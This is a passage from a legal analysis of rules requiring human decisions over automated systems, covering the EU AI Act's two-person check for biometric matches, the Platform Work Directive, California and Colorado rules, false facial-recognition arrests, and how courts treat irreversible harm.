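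The four-year condition is a different sort of severity threshold, based on the gravity of the suspected crime rather than the effect on the person whom the camera identifies. It therefore permits identification for serious crimes, where a mistake can do more harm, since an innocent man mistaken for a murderer has more to fear than one mistaken for a shoplifter. Article 5(2) partly makes up for this by requiring the authorities to consider how serious, probable and widespread the consequences would be for everyone concerned.

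Recital 32 also justifies strict treatment on the grounds that live systems have an immediate impact and leave "limited opportunities for further checks or corrections". This comes closer to addressing irreversible effects than anything in Recital 73. (The Act's reversibility criterion, in Article 7(2), serves a different purpose.) Still, authorisation controls when the police may switch the system on, and a judge who approves a search cannot know whether a later match will be correct.

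Article 26(10) applies to recordings and other existing material. Police searching for a particular suspect or convicted person must request authorisation in advance or within 48 hours. They do not need it for the "initial identification" of a possible suspect if they start from verifiable facts directly related to the crime. If a bank's camera films a man presenting a forged cheque, the exception probably allows police to run the image to find out who he is. A wrong name at this stage can direct the whole investigation at an innocent person. The police still have to document the search in the case file.

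Articles 5(3) and 26(10) also prohibit the police from taking a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output. This prohibition has no exception for urgent cases or for initial identification.

An older rule comes from the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police and criminal justice authorities. Article 11 (*CHAPTER II Principles*, legislation.gov.uk, 2020) requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decisions and provides appropriate safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. Decisions based on sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify people, also need suitable safeguards.

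| Rule | What it covers | Human role | Can a law remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Any action or decision based on a remote biometric match | Two people confirm separately, before the action | Yes, for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum |
| AI Act, Article 5(3) | Live identification by police in public places | Prior authorisation, with 24 hours' grace to request it in urgent cases; no adverse legal decision based solely on the output | No |
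| AI Act, Article 26(10) | Police searches of existing material | Authorisation in advance or requested within 48 hours, except for initial identification; no adverse legal decision based solely on the output | No |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Solely automated decisions with adverse legal or significant effects | A real human part in the decision, or at least intervention on request if a law authorises automation | Partly, if the law provides safeguards |

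The AI Act's two limits are firmer than the directive's because national law can't authorise exceptions, but they protect against fewer effects. Being stopped and questioned in front of one's neighbours may significantly affect a person without being a decision with an adverse legal effect. In that case, only the directive might protect them. Article 14(5) would have covered the stop regardless of its effects.

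All three remaining limits depend on the word "solely", so one officer may be enough. That officer's involvement has to be real, as in the Uber case, but a second person no longer has to confirm the match.

Asylum and migration authorities are subject to different rules, because the limits in Articles 5(3) and 26(10) concern law enforcement and the Law Enforcement Directive concerns criminal matters. If a country lifts the two-person check for its asylum office, an applicant the software mistakes for someone else generally has to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR and the AI Act's general requirements for human oversight.

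### When the rules start to apply

Article 14(5) was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, published in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, moved the date to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* has the same date. Technical standards, guidance and the national supervisory authorities were not ready in time, according to the amending law.

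Article 26(10) has the same new date, but the rules on live identification in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. In December 2026, a police force that searches recorded footage must therefore follow its country's law implementing the Law Enforcement Directive, but not yet the AI Act's rule on such searches.

The Act's high-risk rules cover a system that was on the market before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption applies to the model rather than to each copy, so a shopping centre could buy another unit of an older model in 2029 and still not need two reviewers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design is unchanged, but private users of an unchanged system have no deadline.

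### Does a second person help?

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on whether the two people make the same mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each wrongly accept 20% of 100 false matches. With one reviewer, 20 false matches get through. If the second reviewer's errors are independent of the first's, both accept only four of them, which is 20% of 20. If they always err on the same faces, all 20 still get through.

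Most real pairs of reviewers will fall between these two cases. If *p* is the share of false matches that each reviewer accepts and *r* is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.2 and *r* at 0.5, that share is 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, so both reviewers accept 12 of the 100 false matches.

The two reviewers' errors are likely to be somewhat correlated. Facial recognition software searches a database for the face most similar to the one in the image, so its false matches tend to be lookalikes. If 20 of the 100 false matches are near doubles that would fool almost anyone, and the other 80 are obvious mistakes, both reviewers will accept the same 20. A blurred image also makes the comparison harder for both of them.

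A second reviewer also causes more correct matches to be rejected. Suppose each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of correct matches. Out of 100 correct matches, one reviewer would confirm 90, but two independent reviewers would both confirm only 81. A shop looking for thieves can accept losing nine more correct matches in order to bother fewer innocent customers, but officers looking for an abducted child may not be able to, which is perhaps the best argument for the exemption.

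An error rate of 20% may be realistic even for trained staff. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), the psychologist David White and colleagues asked passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. In a further comparison, they were no more accurate than students. Some officers did very well, but length of service did not explain which ones.

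Reviewing the output of a search is harder still. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White and other colleagues gave people lists of candidates that an algorithm had selected from a large database of passport photographs. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work again did no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners did 20 percentage points better.

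These errors include missed matches as well as false ones, so they can't directly replace the 20% in the example. But they suggest that the choice of reviewers may matter as much as their number. One examiner could easily be more useful than two security guards who have watched a training video, but because the Act requires two people, the examiner alone would not satisfy it, while the guards would if their training counts as "necessary".

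Dowsett and Burton (2015) nevertheless found in *Unfamiliar face matching* that pairs were more accurate than people working alone in all four experiments, mostly because the pair reached the accuracy of its better member. The partners worked together, however, whereas Article 14(5) requires separate verification. The better reviewer therefore cannot persuade the weaker one, but if the match is false, her refusal alone is enough to block it.

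Phillips, Yates, Hu and colleagues (2018) studied combinations of people and software in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the median forensic examiner scored 0.93 and the median student 0.68. Combining one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's was more accurate than combining two examiners' ratings, presumably because a human and a program share fewer mistakes than two humans with the same training.

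That advantage depends on the examiner forming her own view, as she did in the study. Reviewers under the AI Act know from the start that the software has found a match. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) measured the effect of such knowledge. In the experiment, 376 volunteers rated how similar pairs of faces were, and some were told that a computer or another person had already judged the pair to be the same or different. These prior judgments shifted the ratings by a full step on the response scale. They didn't make the volunteers worse at telling matching from non-matching pairs, but they changed how much similarity the volunteers required to call two faces a match.

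It made no difference whether the earlier judgement supposedly came from a computer or a human. This is the most troubling of the five results for Article 14(5), because if the second employee sees that a colleague has confirmed the match, the colleague's answer may sway her just as the software's did. The volunteers were not responsible for a real arrest, and professionals might resist better. But the remedy in Article 14(4) is mild. The system must enable reviewers to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely on it too much.

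An organisation could do more with little effort by hiding each reviewer's answer from the other until both have decided. It could also mix known non-matches into their work, as the EDPS recommends for automated decisions generally. Suppose it plants 50 non-matches and each reviewer wrongly accepts ten. If only two of those are the same, their errors look independent, but if nine are the same, the second reviewer adds very little.

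The Act does not clearly require such a test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes approaches ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A log with two confirmations would satisfy a checklist, but it would not distinguish the pair that lets four false matches through from the pair that lets through 20.

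### Arrests after a false match

Police in Kentucky arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud after facial recognition software matched him to the suspect, and he went to jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after he showed that he was not at the bank when somebody presented the cheque. He then sued the detective for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

On 6 November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), he ruled that the US Constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also held that the detective did not have immunity at this stage. Osorio still has to prove that the detective relied on the match alone.

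Osorio's complaint states that the police department already had a policy that officers could treat a match as a lead but not as proof of identity. If the complaint is right, the arrest happened even though a human was involved and had a sensible rule to follow.

A more recent case led to a much longer detention. In July 2025, US marshals in Tennessee arrested a 50-year-old grandmother named Lipps at gunpoint while she looked after four young children. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that she spent six months in jail and is now suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. Her complaint alleges that the police treated the facial recognition result as sufficient grounds for arrest without corroborating evidence, according to McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026). CaraComp's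 *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026) reports that the police deny wrongdoing.

In another such lawsuit, a Florida man sued several law enforcement agencies in June 2026 (ABC News, *Man sues law enforcement*, 2026). Burt (2026) writes in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* that liability in a case against Reno police depends on how the department trained its officers. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) puts the number of wrongful arrests linked to the technology at over a dozen in recent years. These known cases are weak evidence of how often false matches lead to arrests, because the count may omit people who plead guilty or never learn about the software.

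A second reviewer might have helped Osorio if his resemblance to the suspect was superficial, but could well have made the same mistake when comparing the same two faces. Osorio was cleared by evidence about where he had been. Checking an alibi can expose an error that both reviewers share, because an alibi does not depend on how similar two faces look.

The Kentucky ruling requires evidence beyond the match itself. The AI Act is less clear, since a police force might argue that an arrest is not based "solely" on the system's output if an officer has compared the photographs and agreed. A court could reject that argument and insist on separate evidence, but neither Article 5(3) nor Article 26(10) expressly requires it. Nor does Article 14(5), which two officers could satisfy by carefully comparing the same two photographs without checking where the suspect was on the day of the crime.

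## Laws that list the decisions reserved for humans

The AI Act's two-person rule depends on the technology an organisation uses. A legislature can also list the decisions that a human must make, so nobody has to score a system or argue about whether an effect is significant. The EU did this in 2024 for people who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. About 43 million people in the EU work this way, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

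### Suspending or closing a worker's account

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, requires "a human being" to take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's contract or account, and any other decision of "equivalent detriment" (Article 10(5)). The rule also protects self-employed workers, which matters because platforms often classify their drivers and couriers as self-employed.

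Suppose a food delivery app's software flags a courier as having stolen several meals. Under the GDPR's contract exception, the platform might be able to close the account immediately and have an employee review the case only if the courier objects. Under Article 10(5), the software may flag the courier and recommend closing the account, but the account stays open until a person has decided. Article 10(5) has no exception for contracts or consent. According to Recital 39, workers often cannot refuse consent without damaging their relationship with the platform, so platforms should not rely on consent to process workers' data.

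The courier does not have to show that the decision affects him significantly either. This helps him most when the platform only restricts his account, since losing it permanently would meet the GDPR's threshold anyway. Recital 46 defines a restriction as any limit on a person's ability to work through the account, including limits on access to assignments. The platform therefore cannot avoid the rule by leaving his account open but no longer sending him orders.

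Article 10(5) does not specify how much a person must do to "take" a decision. Uber argued in Amsterdam that its employees had made the deactivation decisions, and a platform could make the same argument here. Under Article 10(2), staff who oversee the software need the competence, training and authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. But that paragraph does not expressly cover employees who decide on accounts. Courts can at least order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, even if it is confidential. Data protection authorities can impose fines up to the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

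Article 11 adds a review after the decision. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and must answer a request for review within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of adopting the decision, or pay compensation if correction is impossible. Read literally, these deadlines can conflict, because a courier who asks for a review on the tenth day may get an answer on the 24th, ten days after the correction was due.

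Refusing to pay for completed work is on Article 11's list but not on Article 10(5)'s list of decisions that a human must make. Software may therefore refuse the payment, and a person reviews the refusal later if the worker complains. A worker could argue that losing a month's pay is of "equivalent detriment" to a suspension, but that argument would be hard to make about the fee for one delivery. Article 10(5) doesn't list rejecting a new courier either, so applicants generally have to rely on Article 22.

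### Four countries out of 27

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline, Stawiska (2026) reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three on 1 December (Italy, Slovakia and Estonia), and the fourth appears to be Lithuania, based on *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026).

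About half of the other countries were debating bills at the start of December, and France was still drafting one. In Germany, the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, was still asking the government for a draft in the autumn (Bronowicka and Kocher, *Employees without Employers*, 2026). On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

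The delay directly harms workers, because an individual generally cannot enforce an EU directive against a private company until the country has transposed it into national law. If software closes a courier's account in Berlin in December 2026, he still depends mainly on Article 22, with its contract exception.

### California: opt out or appeal

American lawmakers have mostly listed areas of life instead of particular acts. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) define a "significant decision" as one that provides or denies someone financial or lending services, housing, education, work or pay, or healthcare. The regulations exclude advertising in one line, whereas the European authorities used several criteria and two examples to deal with it.

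California's rules apply only if software replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) would also have covered software that substantially facilitates a human decision, but the agency dropped that provision from the final version.

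A business must normally let people opt out of having such software decide about them, and a human must then take a real part in decisions about those who do. The business need not offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. It can therefore choose whether to involve a human before the decision or after it. Many businesses will presumably prefer appeals, because only people with a bad result have a reason to appeal.

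California classifies hiring as a significant decision, but an employer need not offer an opt-out from automated hiring if it uses the software only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. California may therefore allow software to reject an applicant without a human ever looking at the application. Similar exceptions cover university admissions and the assignment of work and pay.

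The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

### Colorado: a review, if commercially reasonable

Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024. The governor signed its replacement on 14 May 2026, a few weeks before the original was due to take effect, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* regulates "consequential decisions" in seven areas: education, employment, residential property, financial services, insurance, healthcare, and essential government services and benefits. It also covers software that "materially influences" a decision through a score, ranking or recommendation, even if an employee makes the final choice. If a landlord reads a tenant's automated risk score but also studies the rest of her application before rejecting her, California's rules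 probably don't apply, but Colorado's act still can.

The act has other large gaps. It covers employment only if the work creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so it doesn't cover a driver who works as an independent contractor. Most hospitals and other organisations covered by the federal health privacy law are largely exempt. Activities related to fraud prevention technology are also largely exempt, so the act may not cover blocking a bank account, which the British regulator considers a potentially significant decision.

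A person who receives an adverse decision can request "meaningful human review". The act defines this well, requiring the reviewer to have training and the authority to override the decision, to consider the available primary evidence and not to default to the software's answer. But the company only has to offer the review "to the extent commercially reasonable", so a large landlord could argue that it doesn't have to pay staff to reconsider thousands of rejected applications. The state's attorney general must adopt rules on this by 1 January 2027, and they could give companies less room to refuse a review.

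Only the attorney general can enforce the act. For the first year, the legislature set aside $46,190 and expected the work to take 40% of one full-time employee's time.

The act is due to apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027, but a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay that, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). LawFuel reported that, by June 2026, a court had suspended enforcement until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction. A person rejected by software in January 2027 may therefore have a right to a review before that right can be enforced.

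### The US government's own systems

On 3 April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which applies to federal agencies, not companies. Its definition of high-impact AI, as quoted in Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect".

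The memo combines this general standard with a list, which according to ML Strategies (2025) covers civil rights, privacy, health and safety, and access to education, housing, insurance, credit and employment. DLA Piper (2025) also lists critical infrastructure and the government's own strategic assets, so the category extends beyond effects on individuals. Agencies must look at how they use the output rather than at the underlying technology, which is the opposite of the AI Act's approach to face matching. The memo has only one category, whereas the previous administration had several and Canada has four.

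*Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* lists seven minimum practices that federal agencies must follow for high-impact AI systems, including human oversight and intervention, and remedies or appeals. None of them is a general requirement that a human make each decision. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice but must publish the waiver. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document their compliance, and must stop or pause systems that fall short, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. PolicyRisk listed the OMB memo as in force in May 2026.

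The table compares the directive with the two state laws in five cases where software decides alone, assuming that each law is fully in effect.

| Decision | Platform Work Directive | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| A platform bans a self-employed driver | A human decides first | Opt-out or appeal | Not covered |
| A platform refuses to pay a self-employed courier | Review on request | Listed, but possibly exempt | Not covered |
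| An employer rejects a job applicant | Outside its scope | Listed, but possibly exempt | Review on request, if commercially reasonable |
| A landlord rejects a tenant | Outside its scope | Opt-out or appeal | Review on request, if commercially reasonable |
| An insurer refuses to insure a home | Outside its scope | Not listed | Listed, but insurers under separate state rules count as compliant |

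### Is a list better than a standard?

With a list, the company and the person affected can usually tell in advance whether the rule applies. A courier who loses his account does not need a lawyer to find out that a person should have made the decision, and an inspector can ask the platform who made it and when. Under the GDPR, it remains uncertain whether refusing someone a phone contract for ten euros a month counts as a significant effect. California's list includes instalment plans but not phone contracts, so the refusal is covered only if the contract includes an instalment plan for the phone. That rule is clear, but whether it applies has little to do with how much the customer needs a phone.

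Lists also cover harmless cases. Suppose someone tries to guess the password to a courier's account, and the software locks the account after five attempts. The lock limits the courier's ability to work, so on a literal reading of Recital 46 a human has to decide on it. A court would probably avoid this absurd result, since the lock protects the courier. It might hold, for instance, that a security lock is not a decision about him. But the court would then be interpreting the rule by its purpose, which a list is supposed to make unnecessary.

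Article 10(5) also has no exception for emergencies. If a passenger reports that her driver is drunk, the platform needs an employee on duty to suspend him. Uber can afford a night shift, but a small platform may find it difficult.

A general standard fails in a different way, because a platform cannot easily tell how much a decision will affect a particular worker. If software misreads a courier's identity photo and suspends him for one Friday evening, he loses 90 euros. The platform would probably conclude that one evening is not significant. That would be right for a student who rides occasionally, but wrong for a man who needs the money for his rent on Saturday. Article 10(5) protects both, although an employee must spend a few minutes on the student's case.

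Listing acts identifies serious decisions better than listing areas does. The directive names acts, and suspending or closing a worker's account is nearly always serious. California and Colorado mostly name areas, and decisions within one area can differ greatly in their effects. Cashing a cheque and granting a mortgage are both "financial or lending services" in California, so a person refused either has the same rights. Lawmakers could list acts for platform work because they were regulating one kind of business with a few familiar ways of punishing workers. A law for the whole economy would need a very long list of acts, which would have to be kept up to date.

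Most of these texts therefore add a standard to the list. The directive covers decisions of "equivalent detriment", Colorado includes terms that "materially limit" access to a service, and the federal memo requires a significant or similar effect. These phrases bring back some of the uncertainty, for example over whether cutting a courier's pay by a third is as bad as suspending him. Still, the directive's combination of a list and a standard seems better than either alone, because a suspension is clearly covered and only decisions that the legislature did not name are open to dispute.

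### Suspensions beside permanent bans

None of these lists appears to have been written with reversibility in mind. The directive requires the same human decision for suspending an account as for closing it. Recital 48 justifies this by the "serious impact" on the worker and does not mention whether that impact can be undone.

California likewise lists suspension alongside expulsion for students and alongside termination for workers. Its definition of housing includes both permanent and temporary occupancy, so it probably covers a motel room as well as a family's home. Colorado counts some terms that only delay access to a service, but treats them like terms that effectively deny it. The federal memo uses the word "binding", but an agency can reverse a binding decision on appeal.

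Article 11 of the directive provides for compensation where a platform cannot correct a mistake. This affects only what the worker receives afterwards, not whether a human must make the original decision.

The directive's two lists partly match whether a decision can be reversed, but this is probably a coincidence. The directive requires a human decision before a platform closes an account, and it leaves refusals of payment to later review, when the platform can still pay the money. But suspensions can also be reversed, and they too require a human decision first. Recital 49 groups refused payments with suspensions and closures because all of them threaten a worker's earnings.

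There is a case for treating suspensions and bans alike, because the name of a decision is a poor guide to its lasting effects. A courier may lose only one delivery if the platform lifts his "permanent" ban after an hour, but if a "temporary" suspension lasts three weeks and he misses his rent, he may lose his flat before his account is restored.

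## What makes an effect irreversible

Suppose a courier loses his flat because a delivery platform wrongly suspended him for three weeks. The platform restores his account and pays him what he would have earned, but he doesn't get the flat back.

People could agree on all of these facts and still disagree about whether the suspension was reversible, because the word covers three separate questions.

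### Annulment, restoration and compensation

- Annulment: can anyone cancel the decision?
- Restoration: can the person get into the position they would have been in without it?
- Compensation: can money make up for what they lost?

For the courier, the answers are yes, no and perhaps. Money can cover his move and a higher rent elsewhere, but it may not make up for losing a home next to his daughter's school.

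An effect is irreversible if restoration is impossible, however easy annulment is. Irreparable harm, the courts' term, usually requires compensation to fail as well.

| Wrong decision | Annulment | Restoration | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A city fines a woman for parking a car she had already sold | Yes | Yes, by refunding the fine | Yes |
| An official refuses a fishing licence, and the deadline for appeals passes | No | Yes, if she can reapply and get one before the season opens | Not needed |
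| A city scraps a man's ordinary van because it looks abandoned | Yes | No | Yes, since he can buy a similar van |
| An embassy refuses a visa to a woman whose sister is getting married on Saturday | Yes | Not after Saturday | Only for the air fare and the hotel |

A decision can be legally final without doing lasting damage, as the fishing licence example shows. The visa refusal does lasting damage even though the embassy can cancel it at any time, because the woman will still have missed the wedding.

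Restoring a person means putting them in the position they would have been in without the wrong decision, which may differ from their position before it. Suppose a university wrongly rejects an applicant and admits her a year later. She has the place she applied for, but without the mistake she would be starting her second year. Most effects can likewise be only partly undone, whereas a decision is usually either annulled or not.

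How much can be restored also depends on when somebody corrects the mistake. If the embassy finds its error on Thursday, the woman can still catch a flight. Whether a visa refusal is reversible therefore depends on what the applicant needs the visa for and how long a review takes.

### Size, duration and probability

The size of an effect doesn't determine whether it can be reversed. If a ticket system wrongly turns a fan away from a concert, the loss is small but irreversible, because the fan can never attend that concert.

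Duration is easy to confuse with irreversibility. An effect is permanent if it lasts unless someone changes it, and irreversible if no one can undo it. The shop that permanently assigns a customer to one version of its newsletter can move her to the other tomorrow, so that effect is reversible. The fan's exclusion lasted only one evening, but it is irreversible. Canada's 2023 description of level IV, "irreversible and perpetual", combines the two properties, although an effect can have one without the other.

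Probability matters when an organisation decides how much to spend on preventing mistakes, but a rare mistake is no easier to undo than a common one. If *p* is the probability that a decision is wrong, *L* is the loss it causes and *r* is the share of the loss that a later correction can restore, then the expected loss after correction is *p* × *L* × (1 − *r*). Suppose two programs are each wrong in 1% of cases and each mistake costs the person 2,000 euros, so the expected loss before correction is 20 euros per decision for both. If correction restores three quarters of the loss for the first program and none for the second, the expected loss falls to 5 euros for the first and stays at 20 for the second. A test based only on *L* would treat the two programs alike.

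However, the size of a loss relative to a person's savings can determine whether its consequences are reversible. A loss of 600 euros is easy to restore for someone with savings, but it can lead to eviction for someone without them, and repaying the money later doesn't reverse the eviction.

### What courts mean by irreparable

Courts face these distinctions when somebody challenges a decision and asks the court to suspend it until the judgment. The judge doesn't yet know who is right, so part of the test is whether a judgment in a year or two could still repair the damage.

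The leading Canadian case is *RJR MacDonald Inc. v. Canada (Attorney General)* (1994), in which two tobacco companies asked the Supreme Court of Canada to postpone new rules on health warnings on cigarette packets while they challenged the law behind them. The court applied a three-stage test: there must be a serious question to try, the applicant must face irreparable harm without the postponement, and the court then compares the harm to both sides, including harm to the public.

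The court held that "irreparable" describes the nature of the harm "rather than its magnitude". Harm is irreparable if it cannot be measured in money or cannot be cured, usually because one side could not collect damages from the other. The court's examples are a company going out of business, a company permanently losing its market or suffering irrevocable damage to its reputation, and a permanent loss of natural resources.

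The companies' own loss was only the money they would have to spend on redesigned packets. The court still considered this loss irreparable, because a company that wins a constitutional case may find it hard to recover such money from the government. But the court refused the suspension because each company earned well over $50 million a year and could absorb the expense, and because the public interest in health weighed heavily against a suspension.

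So the court considered magnitude only at the third stage. This order makes it harder to overlook a moderate but irreparable loss, or to suspend a law merely because compliance is expensive. According to *The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule*, some Canadian courts still cited older tests that fold irreparable harm into a general balancing of the two sides' convenience.

The Supreme Court also described rare cases in which the interim ruling effectively decides the dispute, because the person can exercise the right now or not at all. In one, a Green Party leader asked a court for a place in a televised debate a few days away, and a ruling after the debate would have been useless. In another, a lower court had forbidden a pregnant woman to have an abortion. Because her pregnancy was advanced, the Supreme Court decided the whole case immediately rather than just the interim order. In such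 situations judges should examine the merits more closely than usual before they rule, because the effects of the ruling cannot be corrected later.

### When money counts as irreparable in the EU

EU courts grant interim relief only if the harm would be serious and irreparable. The General Court's *GMPO v Commission* (2018), about a small drug company that feared insolvency, adds that the court must be able to foresee the harm with a sufficient degree of probability. The applicant also needs an arguable case. All these conditions must be met, so courts will refuse relief for a huge loss that money can repair or an irreparable loss that is only hypothetical.

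In *Van Breda v Commission* (2014), a company had lost a tender for an EU insurance contract. The president of the General Court found the harm serious because the financial damage was objectively significant. He did not find it irreparable, since a court can normally award money later. The General Court (2025) applied the same rule against Spain in a dispute about bus and coach services.

There are exceptions for financial loss. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Electricite de France SA (EDF) v European Commission* (2013) describes two of them, and the third comes from cases about public contracts:

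- The loss could threaten the company's financial viability before the final judgment.
- The loss would substantially affect its market share.
- A losing bidder for a public contract has a particularly strong case. It need not prove irreparable harm, as a rule only before the contract is signed, but the harm must still be serious.

In the first two exceptions, a later payment may be possible but comes too late to restore the earlier position. A company that has closed cannot use damages to resume business as before, because its staff and customers have gone elsewhere. The third exception exists instead because bidders could hardly ever prove irreparable harm, so requiring proof would leave them without effective protection.

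Judges have had trouble distinguishing "serious" from "irreparable" harm. EDF, the French electricity company, had to invest in a Belgian power plant project or sell it by a deadline, and it argued that a sale could not be undone. The first judge dismissed its application because EDF had not shown serious harm. The company had given no information about its size, and its group had an annual turnover of more than €65 billion. On appeal, the Court of Justice of the European Union found an error of law. It held that a loss can be serious even for a large company, and that a threat to a company's existence is relevant to whether harm is irreparable, not to whether it is serious. Five years later, the order in the drug company's case again covered the threat of insolvency under the heading of seriousness.

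That confusion is understandable, because bankruptcy is both serious and hard to reverse. But it affects the result, because a judge who stops after examining seriousness, as the first judge did with EDF, never asks whether the sale could be undone.

Canadian and EU courts also disagree about whether a loss is irreparable when the person may never collect damages for it. In Canada, the tobacco companies' expenses counted as irreparable for this reason. Under an EU ruling summarised on the legal research site Lexploria, uncertainty about winning compensation is not enough on its own to make a financial loss irreparable. The Canadian view seems closer to the purpose of the test, since a right to damages doesn't restore anything if nobody pays them, but the EU view is easier to apply because the judge doesn't have to predict the result of a second lawsuit.

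Suspending a decision can also do irreversible damage. EU judges therefore consider both outcomes, as the General Court (2025) explained in a dispute over a contract for the digital euro. They ask whether the result could be reversed if the decision took effect now and the court later annulled it, and whether the decision would still be fully effective if the court suspended it and later upheld it. The losing bidder wanted to stop a contract worth up to €58 million. The court's president refused, mainly because a delay could disrupt the whole project and because the bidder's interest was private and financial. He hardly addressed the question about reversal, and did not examine how easily the European Central Bank could leave a ten-year contract after losing the case.

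### When a hearing has to come first

Most of these rulings are about companies. For a person, the nearest equivalent to bankruptcy is running out of money for food and rent, which US courts have considered in cases about when the government may stop paying benefits.

New York City gave welfare recipients seven days to ask a higher official for a written review before it stopped their payments. Afterwards they could have a full hearing, and if they won, the city paid everything it had wrongly withheld, so its mistakes were fully reversible financially. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless required the city to offer an oral hearing before stopping payments.

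The court's main reason was that stopping the payments could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". A payment in June can replace the money missed in April, but it doesn't undo two months of hunger or recover a lost flat. The court also noted that poverty makes the later remedy less useful, because someone looking for the next meal has less time and energy to fight the welfare office. The state's rules allowed 22 working days in total for the later hearing and decision, but officials admitted that they did not meet those limits.

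Six years later, the same court drew the line at disability benefits. George Eldridge had received them since 1968. In 1972 the state agency concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that he was no longer disabled, and his payments stopped after July. He could respond in writing beforehand, but an oral hearing would come only afterwards. Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, wrote for the majority that a claim to an earlier hearing depends on the idea that a later one cannot provide full relief. He named three factors for deciding what procedure the Constitution requires:

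- the private interest at stake;
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much an additional safeguard would probably reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

Reversibility is not a separate factor, but it counts as part of the private interest. Powell accepted that a person who won would receive all the missed payments, so only uninterrupted income was at stake. He acknowledged that people waited more than a year for a hearing and a decision, but disability benefits do not depend on financial need, and a recipient might have savings, a working spouse or a claim to welfare. He also considered medical reports more reliable than the evidence in welfare cases, and thought many more people would ask for hearings if their payments continued in the meantime. The majority therefore did not require an oral hearing before payments stopped.

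Justice Brennan noted in his dissent that after the payments stopped, the Eldridges had apparently lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and the parents and children had to sleep in one bed. The back pay that Powell relied on could not have reversed the foreclosure.

Powell answered the problem of unusual cases by writing that procedural rules depend on the risk of error in "the generality of cases". That is a reasonable way to design a rule for millions of people, but the risk of error is only part of what determines the right time for a hearing. The parties argued about how often the agency's decisions were reversed, with figures from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of one group of appealed ones, but these figures don't measure how many people lost a home while they waited.

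Canadian law treats finality as a reason for more careful procedure. In *Baker v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)* (1999), a Jamaican woman who had worked in Canada for 11 years and had four children there asked to stay on humanitarian grounds. An official refused without interviewing her. The Supreme Court of Canada listed five factors that determine how much procedure fairness requires. One is the decision's role under the statute. A person should get more protection if there is no appeal, or if the decision settles the matter and she cannot apply again. The court treated severity separately from finality, under a factor for how important the decision is to the person's life.

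Finality in this sense concerns whether a decision can be annulled. It overlaps with irreversibility, because a decision that nobody can reopen usually leaves its effects in place, but the fishing licence and the missed wedding show that one can exist without the other. Finality also did not entitle Mavis Baker to speak with the official. The court noted that the statute provided no appeal and that the decision was exceptionally important to her and her children, but it held that written evidence was enough, partly because the official had wide discretion. Baker won her case on other grounds.

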